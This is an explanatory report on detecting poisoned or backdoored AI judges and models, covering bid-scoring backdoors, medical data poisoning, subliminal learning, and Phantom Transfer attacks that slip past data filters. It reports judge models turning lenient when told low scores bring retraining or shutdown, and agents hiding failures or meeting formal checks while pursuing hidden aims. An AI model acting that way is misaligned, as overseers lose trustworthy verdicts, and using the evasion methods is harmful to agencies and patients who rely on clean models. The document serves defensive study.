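Al Masoud and colleagues conclude that good benchmark results cannot guarantee a judge's integrity. Their other main evidence is *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026), which changed only the judge's written grading instructions. The edited rubrics reduced the judge's accuracy by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness in the targeted area, while its agreement with the benchmark stayed near 0.85. Independent evaluators rated the biased rubrics higher than the originals. A random search not designed to cause harm produced one of the damaging rubrics, so a well-meaning editor could do similar damage by accident.

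### Changing only the supplier's name

Swapping suppliers' names, the partial oracle mentioned earlier, is an example of metamorphic testing, a software testing method that T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but does know that the sine of any x must equal the sine of π − x. If a program returns clearly different values for the two, it has a bug. The required link between the two results is called a metamorphic relation.

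Researchers already use the method to look for unfair treatment by language models. Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, gave LLaMA and GPT models pairs of inputs with different demographic details and found biased patterns, especially in tone and sentiment. *GenFair* (2025) generates more varied tests than fixed templates do, to expose biases that depend on a combination of attributes. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses which relations to test first when time and money are short.

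For the bid scorer, the natural relation is that the same bid should get the same score whoever submits it. The tester takes a bid from the archive and makes two identical copies, except that one has the name of the supplier under suspicion and the other has a neutral name. The skill scores both copies, and the tester records the difference, then repeats the procedure with other bids.

The two copies must differ only in the firm's name. Delivery record is one of the agency's criteria, so both copies need to state the same record. Even then, the model may have learned from honest data that a certain firm usually finishes on time. A difference in scores would show that the name affects the score, which the agency may not want, but it would not prove that anyone planted the effect.

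If names are the only worry, the agency can remove them before scoring. This takes less work than testing for name bias and prevents it, except where clues such as addresses and past projects reveal who applied. A test that changes only the names would miss a trigger phrase in the work plan, because both copies would contain it. To catch it, the tester would have to think of rewording that phrase.

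Some tools automate part of this search. The survey describes BiasScope, in which one model repeatedly proposes possible biases and tests whether they mislead a judge. But BiasScope looks for general weaknesses, and a deliberately arbitrary trigger may not resemble any of them.

### How many pairs a small bias takes

Suppose the skill gives the favoured supplier 0.1 of a point too much on average, and the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 1. After n pairs, the average difference has a standard error of 1/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To make it do so 80% of the time, the true bias has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. With σ for the standard deviation and δ for the bias, this gives

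n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)² = (2.80 × 1 / 0.1)² ≈ 785 pairs.

This means 1,570 scorings, which is practical for an automated skill. Detecting a bias half as large would take four times as many. A bias of a third of a point, like the one at the start of this report, would need only 71 pairs.

The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the standard deviation, which the repeatability discussed earlier helps to reduce. Suppose the skill always returns the same score for the same text, and changing the name to the favoured one raises the score by a point in 20% of bids and lowers it by a point in 10%. The average bias is again 0.1, but the standard deviation is about 0.54, so 228 pairs are enough. Some of these score changes would be unrelated to the poisoning, because any change of wording can change a borderline score.

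All this assumes that the tester knows whom to suspect. If any of 1,000 suppliers could be the beneficiary, 1,000 tests at the 5% level would accuse about 50 innocent firms. The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then uses a level of 0.005%, the threshold rises from 1.96 to about 4.06 standard errors, and

n = ((4.06 + 0.84) × 1 / 0.1)² ≈ 2,400 pairs for each supplier,

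or 2.4 million pairs altogether. If a scoring cost one cent, the test would cost about $48,000.

Testing in two stages would require fewer pairs. The tester could try 400 pairs for every supplier, keep the 160 or so suppliers whose average is more than one standard error above zero, and retest those on fresh bids with about 2,750 pairs each. This takes roughly 840,000 pairs in total for the same 80% chance of catching the culprit, which would be worthwhile for a large contract.

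The number of conditions that could trigger the bias is a bigger problem than the number of suppliers. The bias might apply only to bridge repairs, or only when a certain rival also bids. Testing 100 such conditions for each of 1,000 suppliers takes 100,000 tests, and the tester would first have to think of all the conditions. The correction for multiple tests grows slowly, but every combination of supplier and condition needs its own test pairs.

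### Rare triggers and the rule of three

A tester might also draw bids at random, find nothing wrong, and ask how often the skill could still be failing. Let p be the unknown share of bids on which it fails. If the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n bids is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The tester can rule out any p large enough to make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest p that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

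n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 random bids produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

Under the rule, the best result for model merging, no top scores in 80 answers, is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.7%. That is a large improvement on 94%, but it does not establish that the backdoor is gone.

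Suppose that one input in a million contains the trigger. Setting 3/n equal to one in a million gives n = 3 million, so a tester needs 3 million random inputs for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the trigger works only half the time, the tester needs 6 million inputs for the same chance of seeing it work, and 15 million if it works a fifth of the time. An agency with 10,000 archived bids can lower its bound only to 0.03%, which is 300 times the frequency of this trigger.

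Even a test that includes the trigger may not expose the poisoning, because the rule assumes that the tester recognises a failure. A biased judgment in a close call is harder to recognise than a crash, so the tester could score the one triggered bid in 3 million without noticing the bias.

### When the attacker chooses the inputs

The rule of three applies to bids drawn at random from the same source as the test bids, but the supplier who benefits from a backdoor does not submit random bids. If the trigger is a phrase, the supplier can put it in every bid, just as the contestant in BadJudge put the trigger in every answer. Three million clean tests would bound the failure rate at about one in a million for bids from the same source as the test bids, but the rate among that supplier's bids could still be 100%.

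Larger random samples help little, because a trigger could be any one of the trillion three-word sequences that a 10,000-word vocabulary allows. Coverage reports don't help either because, as *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* points out, language models have no separate paths to map. A tester does better to search for suspicious behaviour, as automated auditing agents try to do, than to sample at random.

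Random testing is more useful when the attacker cannot control the trigger, such as a contract value that the agency sets. The trigger's frequency in real tenders then limits the damage it can do. The tester can also include many more high-value contracts than normally occur, so that a rare trigger appears often in the test.

### Asking one judge to check another

A tester without reference scores may ask a second model to check the first one's verdicts. The second model's judgment has no specification either, so someone would have to check that too. Al Masoud and colleagues warn that judges of judges can lead to "infinite regress". They also note that evaluation becomes circular when models from one family both produce the work and judge it.

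*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this circularity in practice. When a judge model marked other models' answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider or family.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority answer served as the truth. The models tended to be wrong about the same pairs, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. If k judges have an average correlation r, their votes are worth roughly

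k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes, so Kohli's nine were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the pairs are ambiguous enough to divide people too, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Better models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models than with each other. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, although its majority was right slightly less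 often than that of the three frontier models alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type of judge.

A tester can easily overcount such evidence by treating every judge's vote as a separate observation. If ten judges score 785 bids, the tester has 7,850 scores but still only 785 bids. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counted every vote separately with one that counted each pair of answers once. In up to 28% of their comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference.

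A panel's agreement also doesn't show whether something has gone wrong. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues reversed some of the reference answers so that the errors fell on judges with a shared weakness. As the share of reversed answers rose to 20%, the panel appeared more independent, going from 3.4 effective votes to 6.0, but verdicts with a strong majority became less reliable.

A checker's written reasons are weak evidence too. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three judge models that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model they were grading. Over 18,240 judgments, the judges became more lenient, and in the worst case their detection rate for unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points. They never mentioned the consequences in their written reasoning. An agency should therefore not tell a checking model what will happen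 to a bid scorer that fails.

### When a second judge helps

Shared errors are a problem when judges vote on the correct answer. They matter less, and can even be useful, when a tester wants to know whether one particular judge has been poisoned. If two judges overrate the same glossy work plans, subtracting one judge's scores from the other's removes the shared error and leaves the effect of any poison that is in only one of them.

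If both judges' errors have standard deviation σ and correlation r, the difference between their scores has variance 2σ²(1 − r). With independent errors, this is 2σ². If the correlation were 0.56, as it is for the three frontier models' right-or-wrong errors, the variance would be 0.88σ², and the tester would need fewer than half as many bids as with independent errors. The second judge can have faults of its own, like the second compiler in Wheeler's test, as long as it doesn't contain the same attack.

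A second scorer is independent of the first if the two have separate origins. If the agency trains both on the same archive, the fifty poisoned records will affect both. A general-purpose model that has never seen the archive avoids that problem, though poisoned web text in their training data could still affect both models. The tester can therefore judge independence better from a record of each model's training data and starting weights than from its brand name.

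A second judge can also score the real bids as they arrive. This partly solves the problem of attacker-chosen inputs, because a supplier has to use a trigger in a real tender to profit from it. The tester can then look for a supplier whose scores from the bid scorer exceed the second judge's by more than other suppliers' do, without having to guess the trigger phrase.

If the trigger adds a full point and the difference again has a standard deviation of 1, about ten of that supplier's bids give an 80% chance of detection. Correcting for 1,000 suppliers raises that to about 33. Even without that correction, detecting a bias of 0.1 of a point would take 785 bids, more than most firms will ever submit. The alarm may also come after the supplier has won contracts. Disagreement could have an innocent cause, such as a second judge that scores the supplier's way of working too low, so it justifies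 an investigation rather than an accusation.

Using several judges can also limit the damage, even if nobody finds the poison. The survey reports that hidden instructions in the graded text succeeded 10% to 19% of the time against committees of seven varied models, while attackers got past single defences 32% to 67% of the time. Those attacks target the input, but a committee should similarly help when one of its models is poisoned, because one inflated score usually makes no difference if the agency takes the middle of seven scores.

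Close calls are again the exception. Suppose the six clean judges are independent and each is equally likely to give a bid a 3 or a 4. They would split three to three 31% of the time, and the poisoned judge would then decide the result. If the clean judges' errors were correlated, they would split evenly less often, which would weaken the attacker here, but they would also all get the same bid wrong more often.

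Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted labels, about 100 in their tests, so that judges aren't checked only against each other. An agency could have several experts score 100 bids without seeing the suppliers' names or the skill's scores. If the differences between the experts' scores and the skill's have a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing them on 100 bids has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 0.28 points. That is precise enough to catch a bad judge or an error that all the models share, but not a tilt of 0.1 points. The comparison would also miss any trigger that doesn't occur in those 100 bids.

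## A poisoned medical model and checks against outside facts

When a judgment rests partly on facts, a verifier can look those facts up instead of asking another judge. Medicine suits this approach because large databases record which drugs treat which diseases and which combinations are dangerous. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Daniel Alexander Alber and colleagues at New York University trained language models on medical falsehoods, then used such a database to catch false claims in the models' answers.

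### How little false text it took

The team worked with the Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use for training. According to the technology site TechSpot, they chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the Pile's documents touched on these topics. The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing articles with false medical claims, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on one of the three fields with them. Models trained on the result gave more false information about the targeted topics and also more harmful answers on other medical subjects. (An account from NYU Langone, the researchers' own hospital, names GPT-4 and Llama 2 as the targets, but the team trained its own models on altered copies of the Pile.)

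The team then poisoned a smaller share of the training data. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the team's finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation raised harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles this took cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that at 0.001%, more than 7% of all answers contained incorrect information, a share that can't be compared directly with the 4.8% increase.

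Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that the team measured harm through blinded clinical review. Reviewers judged passages without knowing which model had written them, so they could not look harder for errors in the poisoned models' work.

The evidence is weaker at the lowest dose. Carew, who summarised the study for other clinicians, gives a p-value of 0.038 for the rise of about 5%. If the poison had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 26. Carew also points out that the team used only one training dataset.

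### Why the exam scores did not fall

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team tried. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, an article on HealthManagement.org, explains that tests such as MedQA and PubMedQA measure knowledge and reasoning, not whether a model spreads misinformation.

An overall exam score can hide damage to one topic. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, 20 of them about vaccines, and the poison makes the model miss five of those 20 that it would otherwise get right. The score falls by half a percentage point. For a model that usually gets 60% right, chance differences in which questions are on the exam move the score by about 1.5 points. Multiple-choice questions can also miss damage because they offer only a few answers, while a patient's open question lets the model bring up any claim it has learned.

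Attackers can also plant falsehoods without changing the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes inserting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, while preserving the model's performance on other biomedical tasks. The researchers confirmed the effect on 1,025 false facts.

A falling score is also poor evidence of poisoning. Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model on text that gave false capitals for some countries, and its score on MMLU, a general exam of 14,042 questions, fell by 4.4 points. The score of a second model, which they trained the same way on the true capitals, fell by almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference was well within chance. Most of the loss came from the extra training itself, which tends to erase some of what a model learned earlier.

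*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) cites the New York study to argue that benchmark performance alone cannot be a primary safety signal. That seems right, because although a benchmark could expose the vaccine poisoning if it included enough open questions about vaccines, its designers would first have to suspect that the topic had been poisoned.

### Looking up each claim

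Better prompts and further training on instructions did little to repair the poisoned models, so the team checked the answers instead. They used a biomedical knowledge graph, which is a database of medical terms and the relationships between them. One entry might record that a certain drug treats a certain disease. The check has four steps:

1. Software picks out the medical terms in the model's answer.
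2. It turns the answer's statements about those terms into short claims, such as "drug A treats disease B".
3. It looks for each claim in the graph.
4. It flags any claim that it cannot find.

Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports a test of the check on 1,000 random passages. According to NYU Langone, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages from the poisoned models. The check runs on ordinary computers and works with any model because it needs only the finished text.

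NYU Langone gives no false positive rate, and the sensitivity is hard to interpret without one, since a checker that flagged everything would have 100% sensitivity. If 7% of passages were harmful and the check wrongly flagged 10% of the others, about three in five alarms would be false. Some false alarms are unavoidable with this design because the software flags claims that are missing from the graph, which may include true claims about new drugs.

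The graph also has to be accurate. TechSpot notes that even curated medical databases contain outdated treatments, and *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) shows that small changes to source text can corrupt a graph that software builds from that text.

Even so, the graph provides an oracle, which BadJudge's graders lacked. A verifier can check a claim such as "drug A treats disease B" against the graph's entries, which do not come from the suspect model. The part of a judgment that a verifier can split into such claims becomes almost as easy to check as a sorted list.

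### Giving the logic to a solver

A knowledge graph checks claims one at a time, but many judgments also depend on how the claims fit together. In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks this for AI agents. A language model breaks the user's request into simple conditions and extracts the relevant facts from a log of the agent's actions, though ordinary code reads some facts directly, such as prices in a structured record. A solver, a program that works out whether logical and arithmetical statements hold, then checks whether the facts meet the conditions.

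In one example, a user wants to visit Paris for at most $800 and, if they fly, needs the hotel booking to start on the day they arrive. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The solver confirms that the $750 total is within budget but rejects the plan because the hotel stay starts the day before the flight lands.

The example also contains a translation error. The user asked for the hotel stay to start on the arrival day, but the formal rule also allows later days. A stay starting on 18 March would pass, and the traveller would have no room for two nights. The solver applies whatever rule it receives, so a proof is only as reliable as the translation. The seL4 proof also depended on its specification, but experts wrote that specification over years, whereas here a model writes a new one for each task.

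The team compared FormalJudge with a model that judged the logs directly and with a model that wrote its own checking programs in Python. All three used Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows their average accuracy over logs from seven agents.

| Test | Model alone | Model with Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Following the user's conditions | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
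| Detecting agents that hide failures | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

These gains are substantial, but the reference answers came largely from other models. In the main comparison, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 voted on each log, so the model inside FormalJudge helped produce the answers FormalJudge was scored against. The third test is stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately broke some agents' tools and knew which ones. But they also wrote FormalJudge's questions around the kinds of deception they expected, which may explain part of the high score.

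Only FormalJudge's solver is immune to persuasive manipulation, although Zhou, Sheng and colleagues describe the whole system that way. In the deception test, a model still had to answer up to 15 yes-or-no questions about each log, including whether the agent had admitted a problem. If each answer were right 98% of the time and the errors were independent, all 15 would be right only 74% of the time. Some mistakes would not affect the verdict, but poisoning could train the model to make the ones that would. The team traces most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to the steps a model performs.

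They also warn that someone could design an agent to satisfy every formal condition while pursuing a hidden aim, which is the main danger with a poisoned judgment skill.

### Splitting a treatment recommendation

Suppose a medical model is choosing between two invented drugs, A and B, for an older patient at risk of a stroke. It recommends 50 mg of drug A twice a day. It adds that drug A is safe with the patient's other medicine and at her level of kidney function, and that it prevents more strokes than drug B but causes some extra bleeding. A verifier can check most of this.

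| Claim | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| Dose: 50 mg twice a day is within the approved range | The drug's label |
| Interaction: none with her other medicine | An interaction database |
| Contraindication: her kidney function is above the minimum | Her latest test result and the label |
| Strokes per 1,000 patients a year: 10 with A, 12 with B | The clinical trial |
| Serious bleeds per 1,000 patients a year: 8 with A, 5 with B | The clinical trial |

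If an attacker had taught the model a dangerous dose, the first check would catch it. A solver could also confirm that the dose is right for the patient's kidney function, not just for a typical adult.

What remains is whether two fewer strokes are worth three more serious bleeds. Let w be the number of serious bleeds that the model treats as equally bad as one stroke. The total harm per 1,000 patients, measured in bleeds, is

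A: 10w + 8
B: 12w + 5.

Drug A is the better choice if 10w + 8 is less than 12w + 5, that is, if w is greater than 1.5. Suppose the clean model's w is 1.3. It recommends B, because the totals are 21.0 for A and 20.6 for B. If the poison raises w to 1.7, the totals become 25.0 for A and 25.4 for B, and the model recommends A. The maker of drug A would gain every patient for whom the choice was this close. A competent doctor could defend either value of w, and all five claims in the table are true in both cases, so the poisoned recommendation passes every factual check.

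The hospital could set w itself and have ordinary code compute the sum, so the model would no longer do the weighing. That would turn the choice into a specification, and a verifier could check it like any other program. But a single value of w would override the preferences of a patient who fears a stroke far more than a bleed. Someone would have to adjust w for her, and if the model did so, the poisoning could bias the adjustment.

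As with the suppliers' names earlier, a tester could swap the two drugs' names and leave their figures in place. This would expose a model that prefers drug A because of its name, but it would miss a poisoned w, which favours drug A because of its figures. To find a poisoned w, the tester would need to compare the model's choices over many patients with those of doctors or a trusted earlier version of the model.

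### When the model leaves a fact out

An attacker can also leave w unchanged and train the model to omit the bleeding figures. In the model's answer, drug A then prevents more strokes and has no apparent downside. Everything the model writes is still true, so a checker that examines each claim in the text finds no errors.

*Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) tests medical models with false evidence, some of which works similarly. One type reverses a contraindication, which a lookup can catch. Another selectively supports a wrong answer, which is harder to catch because a lookup may confirm each part.

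Models are poor at noticing omissions. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (2026) reports 5,332 tests of clinical guidelines with dangerous alterations, such as a removed drug warning or a changed dose. The models chose the altered guideline 56% of the time. The best model overall, DeepSeek Reasoner, was right less than half the time on missing warnings and on dosing errors. GPT-4.1 detected 98% of outdated versions but had no such advantage when the medical content had changed. Having a second model review the recommendation is therefore a weak defence against a missing warning.

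A better defence is to require every recommendation to follow a fixed form, with fields for the dose, interactions, contraindications and rates of the main side effects. Ordinary software can then reject any recommendation with an empty field, so the attacker can omit only facts the form does not require. A longer form leaves less to omit, though no form can list every circumstance that might matter for a particular patient.

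### Correct answers and wrong decisions

The drug example kept the false weighing separate from the facts by design. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether the two are also separate in real models, using false facts that needed no trigger.

In their first experiment, they taught models false capitals and then used the models' answers in a guessing game. The game shows eight cities, one of which is the capital of a given country. A program asks the model seven questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four named cities, and uses the answers to pick a city. The program never changes, so any change in its picks must come from the model.

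A model's answer to a direct question about the capital did not reliably predict its pick in the game. In one run of tests, the smallest model still ranked the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. A factual check would have passed those cases, but they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick had switched from the true capital to the false one. Conversely, after heavier poisoning, eight models ranked the false capital higher at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly, but picked it in the game only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time.

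To repair the poisoned models, the researchers retrained them on the true capitals until they preferred the right answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. A verifier who checked only those answers would have judged the repair a success. But in the game, the same models were right 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among eight cities. Clean models given the same extra training were right 88.4% of the time.

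This test covered three runs of a single model, trained on data in which false capitals had replaced the true ones. When the researchers added the false statements alongside the true ones, the repaired models still got 82.7% of games right. Even in the worse case, the models rarely picked the planted capital, so the damage was mostly confusion. An adviser poisoned this way would be unreliable but would not consistently favour anyone.

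A second experiment is closer to a subtle bias. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police charged 24 people over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose, while Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on passages that gave the correct number but described the 24 as arrested for arson. The models repeated the arrest claim in 58.3% of their responses, and models trained on the accurate wording never did. A checker that compared only the number would have passed those answers, so catching them depends on splitting each claim finely enough to also check what had happened to the 24 people.

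### How splitting limits the damage

An agency can split its bid scorer's work in the same way. Suppose price counts for 40% of a bid's total, delivery record for 30% and the quality of the work plan for 30%, each scored from 1 to 5. Ordinary code can score the price by formula and the delivery record from a list of past completion dates. The model scores only the work plan, and code computes the total with weights the model cannot change.

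Poison that adds a full point to the favoured supplier's work plan score now raises the supplier's total by only 0.3. Even the most blatant poison, which turned a 1 into a 5, could add no more than 1.2. This limit would protect the agency even if it didn't detect the poison or know the trigger, though 0.3 of a point may still decide a close tender.

The protection depends on keeping the model's judgment out of the other two scores. If a supplier finished a bridge three months late after a flood, someone has to decide whether to count the delay against the supplier. If the agency asks the model to decide, the poisoning can affect the delivery score as well.

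## Screening the training data for poison

Splitting up the bid scorer's work limits the damage poison can do. The agency could also try to keep the poison out by screening its archive of past bids before training. If the screening works, nobody has to search the finished model's weights or guess its trigger.

### A very small share can be enough

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest study of poisoning during pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes the 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on training sets of 6 billion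 to 260 billion tokens.

The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to plant a harmless behaviour, which was writing gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents. With 250, it worked in models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

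The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the largest training set was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

For the smallest model, with the usual 12 billion tokens for its size, the share was 0.0035%.

If every document in the largest set were as long as the poisoned ones, the set would contain about 155 million documents, and one in 619,000 would be poisoned. By the rule of three, a person would need to read almost 1.9 million documents at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. A filter would help, but one that caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones would still produce 155,000 false alarms. Checking these at two minutes each would take one person more than two and a half years of full-time work.

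In fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An agency that fine-tunes a bid scorer on its archive is in a similar position.

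Souly and colleagues do not claim that 250 documents would compromise every model in every way. They did not test complex behaviours or models above 13 billion weights, and they did not check whether a pretraining backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. According to Anthropic's account of the study, earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety rules or corrupt code.

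Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects them. This helps the defender only if inspection can find the poison. Inspection probably could have found it in this experiment, because hundreds of random tokens in a row don't resemble normal text.

### What the filters look for

The simplest filter counts words. For each word, it computes

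ratio = (the word's share of all words in the suspect data) / (its share in a trusted reference dataset),

with a small constant added to the bottom so that it never divides by zero. The filter removes every example that contains a word whose ratio is above a threshold. Suppose an attacker has put a meaningless word in 50 of the agency's bids. The word never occurs in the reference data, so its ratio is enormous. If the attacker instead makes "reliable" slightly more common, from 200 to 220 uses per million words, the ratio is only 1.1, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also remove a great many innocent bids.

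A language model can review the examples instead. In one version, the model reads a sample of the dataset, lists any suspicious themes, and checks every example against that list. This can catch a biased passage that uses only common words.

Other filters use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar lists for similar meanings. Activation clustering sorts the examples into groups and looks for an unusual one. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Both can work when the trigger is unknown, as long as the poisoned examples differ consistently from the clean ones.

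With paraphrasing, a second model rewrites every example without first checking it for poison. This is meant to keep the meaning and destroy whatever the attacker hid in the wording. It wouldn't correct a dishonest official's scores in the bid scorer's training data, because rewriting a bid doesn't change its score.

### Attacks that the filters catch

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built an attack to defeat such filters, but first they checked that the filters could stop other researchers' attacks. The table shows the share of poisoned examples that each filter caught.

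| Attack | Word frequency | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | 100% | 100% |
| Bias planted through examples about Israeli dishes | 0% | 100% |
| Quiz answers hidden in the wording of a verdict | Not tested | 100% |
| Quiz answers hidden in the names of flowers | Not tested | 100% |

In the last attack, the model appears to name a flower at random, but each of four flowers stands for one answer to a multiple-choice question. GPT-5 removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

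These results show that screening is worth doing, but only the first row resembles a real search, because there the reviewer knew nothing about the attack. In the other four rows, the researchers told the reviewer how the attack worked, and for the flowers they also supplied the code. In the first row, the reviewer wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples and the word filter flagged none, so the filter is the better choice against a rare trigger word. It would also suit the meaningless word in BadJudge.

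### A preference hidden in numbers

Phantom Transfer builds on a surprising result from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls and then had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that broke a strict format and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, although its training data never mentioned owls. The researchers could not find the preference by reading the numbers, and language models asked to look for it could not reliably find it either.

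The team proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that training has given the teacher its trait by changing the original weights by a small amount t. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jt. If the student starts from the original weights, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJt. The overlap between that step and t is

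tᵀJᵀJt = |Jt|²,

which is never negative. Whatever text the teacher writes, copying it cannot push the student away from the teacher's trait at this first step, and will usually pull it closer.

The proof requires both models to start from the same weights, and the experimental results were mostly consistent with this. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher influenced a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and the traits they tested simplistic.

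Later papers disagree about what the effect requires. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports it between models with different starting weights, training text and architectures. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a simpler account, in which a model's tokens become entangled. Raising the probability of "owl" in one model also raised the probability of "087", and putting "087" in the prompt could make the model favour owls.

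### A poisoned dataset that passed inspection

A public agency is unlikely to train a model on number sequences. But Draganov and colleagues adapted the idea to Alpaca, a common dataset of 52,000 everyday requests. They told a teacher model to love a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer each request in as few words as possible. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching models to be brief.

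Four student models were fine-tuned on each dataset and then asked 50 questions such as "Name your favorite country." When Google's Gemma-3 had written the poisoned data, the students named the target in 51% of answers on average. Students trained on clean data named it less than 1% of the time. The effect also passed from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1, so the attack works even when the model that writes the data and the student don't share a starting model.

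The paper counts 11 defences, including a baseline that removes 10% of the examples at random. The table shows results for six of the 11, averaged over four targets and four students. In the "informed" versions, the word filter had a clean copy of the same dataset for reference, and the model reviewer had a description of the attack, including its target.

| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | Answers naming the target after training |
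|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Random removal | 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Model reviewer | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Model reviewer, informed | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | – | 36% |

Each of the four filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. On a clean dataset, the ordinary word filter flagged 3.6% and the ordinary model reviewer flagged 7.8%, so the reviewer flagged a larger share of the clean data than of the poisoned data. The word filter mostly flagged examples for irrelevant features such as code formatting.

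The team tried the other five defences only with GPT-4.1 Mini as the student. After each of the four embedding filters was applied, the student still named the target in 30% to 82% of answers. Those filters had an especially hard task because every example was poisoned, so there were no clean examples for the poisoned ones to stand out from.

The last defence was a classifier, a small model that the researchers trained on labelled examples of clean data and all four kinds of poison. No real defender would have such labels. The classifier identified the right category only 30% to 40% of the time (the main text and appendix differ), compared with 20% for random guessing. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but under the other three attacks the student still named the target in 34% to 56% of answers.

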